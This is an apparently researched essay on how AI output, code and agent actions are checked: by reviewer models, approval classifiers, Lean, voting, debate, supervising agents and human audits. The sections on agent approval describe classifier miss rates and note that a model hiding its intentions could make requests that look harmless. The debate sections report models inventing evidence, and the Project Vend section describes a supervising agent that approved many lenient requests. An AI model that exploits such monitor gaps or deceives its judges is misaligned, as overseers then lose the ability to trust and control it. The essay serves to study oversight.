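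OpenAI reports that developers change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The share is 53% for pull requests written by people and 46% for those written entirely by Codex. Because the reviewer and Codex are the same underlying model, OpenAI monitors this comparison for signs that the reviewer is missing Codex's mistakes, and it finds the similar rates reassuring. But the comparison is a weak test, because a fault that the reviewer can't detect produces no comment and so can't lower either percentage.

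Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the share of the company's pull requests receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced its review service, and that engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. But an engineer who thinks a comment is wrong may ignore it without marking it. She may also agree with a comment and leave the code unchanged, which is one reason why OpenAI's 53% and Anthropic's 1% can't be compared.

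### How many faults the reviewers miss

Neither company's figures show how many bugs its reviewer overlooks. Measuring that requires knowing in advance where the bugs are. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) took 174 bugs that developers had fixed in open-source projects, traced each to the pull request that introduced it, and had AI systems review that pull request. Comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful 78% of the time, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs. A company that looked only at the quality of the comments would not have known how many bugs the reviewer missed.

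The best systems in that test, which used models up to GPT-5.2, found about a third of the bugs. Newer models do better. Yang and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, built a similar test from 1,000 bugs in 98 open-source projects. Claude Opus 5 identified 71.9% of the bugs in its first five comments, compared with 47.7% for Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier. Microsoft sells a competing review tool and ran the models with its own software, but it did not make the top-scoring model.

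Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs in this test before merging, and people found the other half only later. Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the first group and 64.2% of the second. The second figure matters more for a company that already has human reviewers, because it suggests that the model could catch almost two-thirds of the known bugs they miss. The paper's estimate that people and the model together would catch 82.1% of the bugs is the average of 100% and 64.2%, since people caught every bug in the first group by definition. Neither group includes bugs that nobody has found.

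Performance fell by up to 25.5% on private code from two large industrial code bases. Only 22.8% of its bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. That difference explained just a fifth of the performance gap. The models may also have seen some of the public code and its later fixes during training. A company with old private software should therefore expect lower performance than the headline figure. The models also did worse on large changes, which tired human reviewers would most like to hand over.

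Tests on artificial bugs can overstate a reviewer model's ability even more. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested five models using a score that combines the share of faults found with the share of reports that are right, where 1 is perfect. They scored 0.847 on synthetic examples and 0.066 on real pull requests.

### How often they reject good work

The tests above count missed bugs but not false alarms on correct code, because nobody can be sure that a real pull request has no other bugs. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) avoids this problem by using pairs of small hardware designs, one correct and one faulty. Twelve models judged 114 pairs each. Together they missed 59 faulty designs and rejected 325 correct ones, for a hit rate of about 96% and a false-alarm rate of about 24%.

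The models had a combined d′ of about 2.4, close to that of the human reviewer in the invented example, but a much lower threshold for flagging an output. Such a model would make a poor gate because, if it checked her 1,000 daily outputs, of which 50 are faulty, it would flag 226 sound outputs along with 48 of the faulty ones.

The reviewer model could still help her decide what to read. She has time for all 274 flagged outputs, and at her usual hit rate of 80% she would stop about 38 faults a day, compared with the 16 she stops by reading 400 outputs chosen at random. The gain depends on the model's threshold, since the weakest models in the test rejected more than half of the correct designs and would flag more than she could read. It also depends on how hard the work is, since the models' average accuracy fell from 86% to 67% on a harder set of designs.

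A reviewer model's rejection can count as a false alarm even when the model has found a real defect. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models reviewed patches that looked plausible, many of them wrong. Of their 232 rejections, 27 were of patches that counted as correct. In 24 of those 27 cases, the model had described a real defect. Usually the project's official fix had the same defect, which is why the patch counted as correct. Of the other three rejections, one described a defect that did not exist, and two could not be settled.

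The same study found the opposite problem. Haiku, a small model, accepted 28 wrong patches in one setting. In 16 of those reviews, it named the defect but passed the patch anyway. A company that acts only on the verdict would miss the defects described in those 16 reviews.

Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers received reviews written by a model. These developers found a greater number of minor problems than developers without the reviews, but not a greater number of serious ones, and they saved no time. The reviews had drawn their attention to whatever the model mentioned.

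### Approving an agent's actions

In Claude Code's auto mode, a program that Anthropic calls a classifier replaces many approval prompts. Its task is simpler than a code reviewer's, since it decides whether an action may go ahead and acts on that decision without waiting for a person.

Actions that can do little damage, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project, skip the classifier. It checks the rest in two stages. A fast filter, which Anthropic tuned to block anything doubtful, answers yes or no. If it blocks an action, a slower stage reasons about the same evidence and either confirms the block or lifts it. Anthropic published these results in March 2026:

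| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Unwanted actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can cancel alarms but not raise them, so it removes most false alarms but increases misses. The value of this tradeoff depends on how disruptive false alarms are. Here, a false alarm usually leads to one retry, because the agent receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer approach. The system escalates to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

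The 17% is about nine of 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample includes only cases that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a pull request has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history.

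A 17% miss rate is much lower than that of the paid testers described earlier, who stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw. When Anthropic gave the classifier the same commands, it stopped 89%, and that rate did not fall as sessions got longer.

The testers had refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Requiring the testers' approval as well as the classifier's would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. With reviewers as inattentive as these, adding human approval to the classifier would have caused delay and made the system almost no safer.

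A careful expert might have done much better than the testers, but Anthropic did not test any. The company accepts that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who studies every action, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. All these figures are Anthropic's own. Among the flagged sessions described earlier, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

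OpenAI has a similar system for Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it approves about 99% of the requests it receives. As with human approval, we can't tell from that rate alone how many dangerous actions get through. In a test with artificial cases, the system refused 90.3% of unwanted actions.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that the system offers no guarantees and that people have misled it. It also judges each request as it arrives, so a model hiding its intentions could make requests that look harmless. OpenAI therefore also relies on other monitoring, including monitoring of the model's reasoning.

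### Reading a proof and checking it formally

A model that reads a mathematical proof works much like a human referee, deciding whether each step is convincing. It may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the proof. It can also reject a proof for bad reasons, and then nobody knows which model to believe. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that when a mathematician asked GPT-5.6 Sol about a proof from another OpenAI model, it called the proof "a serious hallucination". That response is not good evidence against the proof, which may have been hard to follow.

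Lean avoids the problem by checking proofs mechanically instead of relying on judgement. It is a programming language in which a person or a model writes out a statement and its proof in full detail. A small program then accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from results it has already checked. It rejects a proof with a gap even if every language model would accept it.

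But Lean only checks that the proof establishes the formal statement. People have to decide whether that statement is the one they meant. For example, the twin prime conjecture, which is still unproved, is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Suppose a model writes this in Lean as "for every number *n*, there are primes *p* and *q* larger than *n* that differ by at most 2". This allows *p* and *q* to be the same prime, so the statement follows from Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would rightly accept the proof, and someone who read only the paper's title would think that a famous problem had been solved.

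Checking the statement is usually far less work than checking the proof. But the definitions the statement relies on can be long, and a second model may misread the original problem just as the first did.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts on 372 groups of results, after an unreleased model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI described the manuscripts as "raw research data" and warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

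Errors appeared within a day. On October 7, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign and revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, assumptions and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The wrong sign invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. Lean would have rejected a step with the wrong sign, provided the formal statement was correct.

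Accounts differ on who found the mistake. Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that an internal audit found it. Even if OpenAI is right, the audit came after publication. The 17 manuscripts withdrawn or revised are 2.4% of the total, which is best treated as a minimum error rate, since few people can have read the rest closely in so short a time.

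Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the more than half that have no Lean proof. Someone has to read those manuscripts, and the writing makes that difficult. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was kinder about the papers he looked at, which he thought gave better credit to other mathematicians' work.

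A Lean proof would settle whether such a result is true, but it would not make the argument easier to understand. Mathematicians also read proofs to find methods they can use elsewhere, and Mint reports doubts about whether these manuscripts are clear enough for that.

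## When groups of models vote, debate or supervise one another

Besides having one model review another's work, developers take a vote among many answers, have models debate one another, or put one agent in charge of others. They do this to get more reliable results without having a person read everything.

### Voting

The simplest method is to ask the same question several times and keep the most common answer. The answers can come from different models or from a single model, because a model's word choice is partly random and its reasoning may differ each time.

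Voting helps if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. The table shows how often a vote gets one question right if the answers are independent and a tie counts as a failure.

| Chance that one answer is right | Wrong answers | Vote of 5 right | Vote of 25 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | All the same | 68% | 85% |
| 40% | All the same | 32% | 15% |
| 40% | All different | 66% | Over 99.9% |

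In the second row, the model is right 40% of the time if asked once, but a vote of 25 answers is right only 15% of the time. Voting reinforces the common mistake and can also hide the model's uncertainty. If the system reports only the winning answer, nobody sees that ten of the 25 answers were different. A system that recorded the split could send close votes to a person.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, took a vote among five answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Voting raised accuracy on arithmetic problems from 81% for a single answer to 99%, but hardly changed it on professional medicine questions, from 78.7% to 79.4%. A likely reason is that arithmetic slips lead to many different wrong numbers, whereas a model that has learned a medical fact wrongly tends to choose the same wrong option each time.

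Choi and colleagues also prove that a vote becomes almost certain to succeed as the group grows, even if the right answer has much less than half the votes. Their guarantee applies to groups of more than *K*/Δ² voters, where *K* is the number of possible answers and Δ is the right answer's lead over the most common wrong one. With four options and a lead of 40% to 30%, that means more than 400 voters, though smaller groups often do well. The proof assumes the right answer is the most likely one, so it doesn't cover the second row of the table.

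Adding weaker models to a vote can substantially lower a group's accuracy. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested groups of three models on 100 questions from each of three benchmarks, repeating each test five times. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, GPT-4o-mini alone got 82.6% right. When two copies of the much weaker Mistral-7B voted with it, the group got 65.8%.

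The same group scored 90.2% on school maths problems, close to the 93.2% that GPT-4o-mini scored alone, even though each Mistral model was right only about a third of the time. Two weak models rarely arrive at the same wrong number, whereas they can easily pick the same wrong option out of four. The program must usually have kept GPT-4o-mini's answer when all three differed, because the group could not otherwise have scored so high.

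### Debate among equals

Researchers use the word "debate" for two methods. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue before a judge, who may be less capable than either. They hoped that each system would expose the other's false claims. In 2023, Yilun Du and colleagues described a version with no judge, in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, sometimes over several rounds. The most common answer at the end becomes the group's answer.

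Choi and colleagues tested the version without a judge to find out how much of its benefit comes from the discussion and how much from the vote. They used five copies of Qwen2.5-7B on seven benchmarks, some of which appear here:

| Task | One model | Vote, no debate | Vote after two rounds | Vote after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81% | 99% | 76% | 67% |
| School maths | 87% | 94% | 89% | 83% |
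| Professional medicine | 79% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| Common sense | 82% | 83% | 86% | 84% |
| Average of all seven | 72% | 77% | 74% | 70% |

Two rounds of debate tripled the number of answers the models had to write and scored lower on average than the vote alone. Without the arithmetic task, the vote and the two-round debate are level at 73%. With another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, the vote leads by about 2.5 points even without arithmetic. So the results are good evidence that voting provides most of the gain, but weaker evidence that debate usually does harm.

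To explain the results, Choi and colleagues model debate as a process in which agents count one another's answers. Suppose each of five agents starts with 6 points for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, so it gives the right answer 60% of the time. After each round, every agent adds a point to an answer for each agent that gave it, including itself. On average, three of the five answers are right, which makes the score 9 to 6 and keeps the chance of a right answer at 60%. If four are right, the chance rises to 67%, and if only two are, it falls to 53%. The expected chance of being right stays the same from round to round, which makes the process what mathematicians call a martingale.

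The conclusion follows from the assumption that agents count answers and ignore the reasons given for them. An agent that could recognise a better argument would improve on average. The experiments provide stronger evidence, because the average accuracy of individual agents stayed roughly the same from round to round. Even then, a vote can become less accurate, because agents that have read one another's answers no longer make independent mistakes.

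Wynn and colleagues found that debate often lowered accuracy. They tested ten combinations of models on three benchmarks, comparing each group's vote before and after two rounds of debate. Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons, though many of the changes were small. Voting had already lowered the MMLU accuracy of the group of one GPT-4o-mini and two Mistral models to 65.8%, and debate lowered it further to 58.8%.

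The models switched from right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. This could happen even if wrong arguments were no more persuasive than right ones. For example, if 80 of 100 answers are right and a tenth of each kind flips, eight become wrong and only two become right. But the models were also most likely to give up a right answer when no other model agreed with it, which suggests that the number of models on each side influenced them.

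The researchers then told the models that they would earn a payoff for each correct answer. This did not significantly reduce the harmful changes, and in many cases there were more of them. In the chatbot experiment described earlier, a small bonus and immediate feedback doubled the share of faulty advice that people rejected. The comparison isn't exact, because the models got only an instruction and no feedback. The standard prompt may also have encouraged the models to defer to the other agents, since it told them to use those agents' reasoning as advice and give "an updated answer".

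Debate helped some mixed groups. When GPT-4o-mini debated with two Llama models, the group's score on school maths rose from 88.4% to 92.8%. The group still scored slightly below GPT-4o-mini alone, as did every group in which weaker models outnumbered it. A company that knew which model was best would have done at least as well by asking only that one. These were small models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may switch from right answers to wrong ones less often.

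### Debate before a judge

When the best model's work is what needs checking, asking only that model is no solution. Debate before a judge is meant for this situation, and some recent results are more encouraging. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A second copy, the critic, then agreed or disagreed with the answer, and the two argued their positions. A weaker model read the exchange and decided whether the answer was right.

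Elasky and colleagues compared judges who heard both the first model and a critic with judges who heard only the first model defending its own answer. They scored how well the judges identified both right and wrong answers on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding the critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models, including Claude Opus 4.6 judged by Opus 4.5. In those three pairs, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, without rejecting many more right ones. The critic made no detectable difference for the other two pairs.

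Elasky and colleagues trace the difference to two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says. For example, if the critic names an input on which a program fails, the judge can work through the program on that input. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges checked less when they had a critic, treating its objection as one more opinion to summarise. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the pairs that benefited were also the most capable.

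Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, so this "debate" resembles the reviewer models in the previous section, with a weaker model making the final decision. The comparison may also overstate the critic's benefit, because the baseline was a one-sided defence that made the judges more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong.

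These results are consistent with the studies of debate among equals. In those studies, every model had a vote, so weak models could worsen a strong model's results. Here, a strong critic supplied information to a weaker judge. The critic was also free to agree with the answer, so its opinion was evidence even before it gave any reasons.

When researchers assign the sides in a debate, a debater's position is no evidence of which side is right, so judges have to rely on the arguments. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, assigned two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 to argue for opposite statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as early US policy on supersonic aircraft. The share of people choosing the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among those who read a debate, but went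 from 51% to 49% among those who questioned a single advocate.

People clearly learned something from hearing both sides, but they still did only a little better than the 50% expected from guessing between two statements. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. These judges already knew most of the answers, so a debate had fewer mistakes to correct, and a persuasive false argument could turn more right answers into wrong ones.

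Larger panels helped people more than models. Giving some human judges' votes more weight than others raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no way of combining AI judges significantly improved their accuracy. When panels of similar AI judges discussed a case, a minority with the right answer gave way more often than a minority with the wrong one, even when the correct minority had been more confident. In diverse panels, minorities with the wrong answer gave way more often.

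Assigned sides can also encourage debaters to mislead the judge. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested six pairs of models on finding errors in answers written by other models. If each pair had settled on the right verdict whenever either model knew it, the pairs would have made 18% to 77% fewer mistakes than the better model alone. But when the models competed to persuade a judge, four of the six pairs did much worse than their better model. The debaters invented evidence and made overconfident claims.

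Telling the models to reach agreement avoided most of that, but they then repeated each other's arguments almost word for word, and a strong model often dropped a correct objection to agree with a weak one. The best results came from Chen and colleagues' own version, in which the models tried to supply evidence the other had missed and conceded points that were correct. Only this version did better on average than the stronger model alone.

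### Putting one agent in charge

A supervising agent can assign work, approve requests or combine other agents' results, but this authority doesn't improve its judgement. Choi and colleagues also tested a debate in which a central agent read all the answers and wrote a new one each round. With Qwen2.5-7B, the average after two rounds was 66%, compared with 72% for one model working alone. The orchestrators that Kim and colleagues tested did far better on financial analysis, where the work could be divided.

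Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied how teams of AI agents fail by running seven multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks. Six experts helped to develop a list of 14 types of failure, called MAST. These fall into three groups: poor specification of the task or roles, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate verification. The dataset has since grown to 1,642 records of agents' work, which a language model sorted into these categories.

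Missing or incomplete checks account for 8.2% of the failures, and checks that approved faulty work account for another 9.1%. MAST groups these with runs that stopped too early, for a total of 23.5%. About three-quarters of the failures fall in the other two groups, so better checking at the end would not have addressed most of the underlying causes. It might still have caught many of the resulting errors, since a final check can reject bad work whatever its cause.

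*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) uses the same categories for agents that investigate the causes of faults, and reports that verification failures strongly predict failure of the whole task. Part of that link is unavoidable, because a checker can only approve an error if one exists, and failed runs contain more errors.

Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair ChatDev, a system in which agents play roles in a software company. Giving the chief executive agent the final say raised the success rate by 9.4%. Adding a check of the finished program against the task's overall objective raised it by 15.6%. The first change also made the agents' roles clearer, so the 9.4% gain may not be due to the chief executive's judgement.

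Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of an experiment in which Claudius, an agent based on Claude, ran a small shop in the company's offices. Claudius had lost money in the first phase, partly because employees talked it into discounts and free goods. Anthropic then added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. It set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions.

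The number of discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. Cash refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up all the revenue from a sale, whereas a discount gave up only part of it. The two agents sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence".

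The shop did start to make money, but Anthropic thinks this may have happened despite the chief executive. Claudius was running on newer models by then and had better tools, including a record of what each item had cost. Employees had also grown tired of pressing it for deals, which may explain some of the fall in discounts.

Anthropic gives more credit to procedures. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius now had to look up the price and delivery time before making an offer. Prices went up and waits got longer, but the offers became more realistic. Adding a separate agent to design and sell merchandise also worked better than adding a manager, perhaps because each agent had a clear job. Anthropic changed several things at once and kept adjusting them, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

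A supervising model can be much stricter than Cash was. One example is the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which was strict with dangerous commands. It has a narrower task than a chief executive and never sees the agent's explanations. Cash was the same underlying model as Claudius, shared many of its blind spots, and discussed business strategy with the agent it was supposed to restrain.

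### What the better arrangements had

The most striking improvement in these experiments came when Choi and colleagues used the answer key to lock in any right answer during a debate, so that no agent could be talked out of it. After five rounds, average accuracy was 83%, compared with about 70% for ordinary debate and 77% for a vote. This is an upper limit, because nobody has the answer key in real use. When the researchers instead steered the agents towards the majority's answer, the average was about 76%, roughly the same as for a vote before any discussion.

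Many tasks allow answers to be partly checked without an answer key. A program can run code, and a shopkeeping agent can look up a supplier's price. In Chen and colleagues' cooperative debate, a program checked that every passage a model quoted appeared word for word in the source. This prevents invented quotations, but a model can still misread a real one.

Debate also works better when the participants know different things. In earlier experiments that Elasky and colleagues review, debaters could read a passage hidden from the judge, and debate helped by bringing out the relevant parts. The advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage too. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, is a weaker way to create differences because a role adds no new facts. When Choi and colleagues tried this on medical questions, debate did only slightly better than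 voting, at 84% against 82%.

A group of models can fail to use information that one of its members has. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) identifies 1,430 records in which agents failed to use evidence properly. In 300 of them, the evidence was available, but an agent ignored it or did not share it with the agents that needed it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting team in which agents criticised one another's estimates until a correct minority view disappeared. In another team, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident forecast without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

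A check also needs the power to stop the work and a reason to use it. An employee proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash had the authority to refuse, but it called the idea "brilliant" and prepared to go ahead. Cash cancelled the plan after another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. That employee had no more control over the shop than Cash did, but knew something neither agent had considered. Anthropic gave Claudius no way to pay, so a person had to be involved in every purchase.

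Even a strict check can move a problem elsewhere if it covers only one part of the work. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that checking each component can't replace checking the whole system, because some failures arise only from how the parts interact. The AI chief executive would have seemed a success to anyone who counted only discounts, because the refunds and store credits showed up only in the shop's overall accounts.

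## Where human review does most good

When people can't check everything an AI system produces, they have to choose which outputs to read, and whether to read them before or after release. A company can require approval for every action, or only for actions that are costly or impossible to undo. It can have models check everything first and send a person the cases where their verdicts differ or their confidence is low. It can also release everything, then either audit a random sample or inspect the outputs and reverse the faulty ones.

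### What each design catches and delays

The reviewer in the invented example can read 400 of the 1,000 daily outputs and catches 80% of the faults in what she reads. Suppose that 100 of the outputs can't be undone, such as payments and deletions, and that these contain 5 of the 50 faults. On average, the designs would perform like this:

| Design | Outputs that wait for her | Faults found (of 50) | Irreversible faults that take effect (of 5) |
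|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything (needs two and a half reviewers) | 1,000 | 40 | 1 |
| Approve a random 400 and release the rest unread | 400 | 16 | 3.4 |
| Approve only the 100 irreversible outputs | 100 | 4 | 1 |
| Approve the 100 irreversible outputs and inspect 300 others after release | 100 | 16 | 1 |
| Release everything and audit a random 400 | 0 | 16 | 5 |

The second and fourth designs take the same amount of reading and find the same number of faults, but the fourth delays a quarter as many outputs and stops most of the irreversible faults. It requires someone to know which outputs can't be undone, but not to predict which are faulty. Irreversible actions may be rare. In Anthropic's study of agents on its API, 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible.

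Reviewing output afterwards works only if someone finds the fault before much depends on it. A shop can correct a wrong price in a moment, but some customers may already have paid it. If another model has used the faulty output, someone may also have to redo the work that relied on it.

Sending a human only the outputs on which models disagree can save much more reading. Suppose two reviewer models check all 1,000 outputs. Each misses 10% of faults, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, and each independently flags 5% of sound outputs by mistake. Both flag about 45 outputs, nearly all faulty, which go back for repair. They disagree on about 95, which contain four or five faults, and the human reviewer can read those in a quarter of her day. Both pass the other 860, which contain about three faults. A disputed output is about 15 times as likely to be faulty as one that both models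 pass.

If the models' errors were more strongly correlated, at 0.8, both models would pass the same four or so faults and disagree on only two. Escalating cases when a single model is uncertain has a similar weakness, because a model that has learned something wrong may be sure of its answer.

### When the risk score is wrong

Instead of choosing 400 outputs at random, the reviewer could read those that a program rates as riskiest. If they contain 40 of the 50 faults, she catches 32 and misses 8. Another 10 are among the outputs she doesn't read, so 18 faults get through, compared with 34 when she chooses at random. In general, if the outputs she reads contain *F* faults, 50 − 0.8*F* get through:

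| Risk score | Faults in the 400 she reads | Faults she catches | Faults released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 40 | 32 | 18 |
| No better than chance | 20 | 16 | 34 |
| Misleading | 10 | 8 | 42 |

A misleading score is worse than none, because the reviewer finds 8 faults a day instead of the 16 she would find at random. She may not be able to tell that the score is at fault, and might conclude that the system has improved. To discover the problem, someone has to read some of the low-scored outputs. If a colleague with the same hit rate read a random 50 of them each day, she would find about 13 faults in a five-day week if the score were misleading, but only about 3 if it were good.

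A score can also predict the faults that people already find better than the ones they miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of a commercial program that scores mammograms. The older version gave its highest score to 87% of the cancers found at screening, but to only 45% of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a woman has been cleared and before her next screening. The newer version raised the first figure to 94% but left the second almost unchanged. Some interval cancers probably grew after the scan, so no score could have found them. But a developer who tested the program only on cancers found at screening would have overestimated how much the new version helped.

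It can be hard to tell which written outputs are risky. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint about policing, Relins and Birks (2026) point out that the stakes depend on who uses a document and for what. An AI-written summary of an incident may seem like routine paperwork, but a supervisor might rely on it to decide whether a vulnerable person needs protection. The risks from many small uses can also add up if every officer's reports and evidence summaries pass through the same model.

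One answer is to require human review before important decisions instead of for every document. The force could let most summaries through unchecked but require the supervisor to read the original report before she decides. This depends on people recognising important decisions when they come up, including decisions not to act.

### What a random audit can find

In an audit, a reviewer reads randomly chosen items to learn how well the system is working. If a share *f* of items is faulty and she catches a share *h* of the faults she reads, the chance that she finds none in *n* items is (1 − *fh*)^*n*. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, she needs to read this many:

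| Share of items that are faulty | Perfect reviewer | Reviewer who catches 80% of faults |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 74 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,744 |

These numbers hardly depend on how much the system produces, as long as it produces far more than she reads. An audit of 373 items is almost as informative about ten million outputs as about ten thousand, whereas approving every output would take a thousand times as much work.

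If she reads 373 items and finds nothing, she can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% are faulty. This assumes her hit rate is 80%. At 70%, the radiologists' rate in the planted-cancer study, she would need to read 427. If she can't recognise a certain kind of fault, reading more items won't reveal it.

Measuring how common faults are takes a larger audit. If a reviewer finds three faulty items in 373, her best estimate is that about 1% are faulty, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 3%. A sample spread over a month may also miss a failure that affects every output for ten minutes.

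An audit does little to stop individual faults. If a system makes 10,000 outputs a day and 100 are faulty, a reviewer who reads 373 of the outputs will catch about three of the faulty ones. The benefit comes later, if someone finds out why those three went wrong and fixes the cause. This makes an audit a poor defence against a rare disaster. If one action in 100,000 deleted a customer's database, the reviewer would have to read about 374,000 actions to have a 95% chance of catching one deletion, and by then the system would probably have deleted several databases.

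### The Swedish breast-screening trial

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether a program could select the scans that needed a second reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure.

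The program gave each scan in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 9 or less, and two read each scan that scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. On scans that scored 8 or more, the program also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists could see the score from the start but had to choose to reveal the marks, and they were instructed to do so only at the end of the reading.

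Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results after two years of follow-up. The table combines them with the earlier ones:

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
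| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support cut the number of readings by 44% and raised the number of cancers found by 29%, with almost no increase in false alarms. In this case, reducing the reviewers' workload did not make the check worse.

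The result for interval cancers is less clear. The trial mainly tested whether AI support would increase their rate by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower in the AI group, and the statistical uncertainty ranges from 35% lower to 18% higher, just inside the limit. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "Fewer missed cancer cases" based on 82 interval cancers in the AI group against 93 in the control group, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41).

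Screening with AI support found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. The rise in sensitivity doesn't show how many would have been harmful. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so any additional cancer found raises it, even one that would have stayed harmless. Hernström and colleagues think many of the extra cancers mattered, because most were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and the lowest grade of early, non-invasive cancer did not increase.

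The radiologists often overruled the program. It rated 1.2% of the scans it analysed as extra-high risk, and the radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9%. Recalling all of them would have led to hundreds more false alarms.

Hernström and colleagues wanted the score to shift the radiologists' threshold for recalling a woman, an effect they call a "beneficial bias". But the trial changed the number of readings and gave the radiologists risk scores and marks at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributed.

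### Why the result may not carry over

At least one radiologist read every scan in MASAI, so the trial did not test what happens when nobody reads the low-risk cases. Its results therefore don't show whether a software company can safely let 60% of its changes through unread. Gommers told The ASCO Post that the study does not support replacing health professionals with AI.

The radiologists also answered the same question about every scan, which was whether to recall the woman. Biopsies showed whether they were right to recall her, and later diagnoses revealed many of the cancers they had missed. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience of reading screening scans. The trial tested one AI program in one region of Sweden, so even other screening programmes might get different results.

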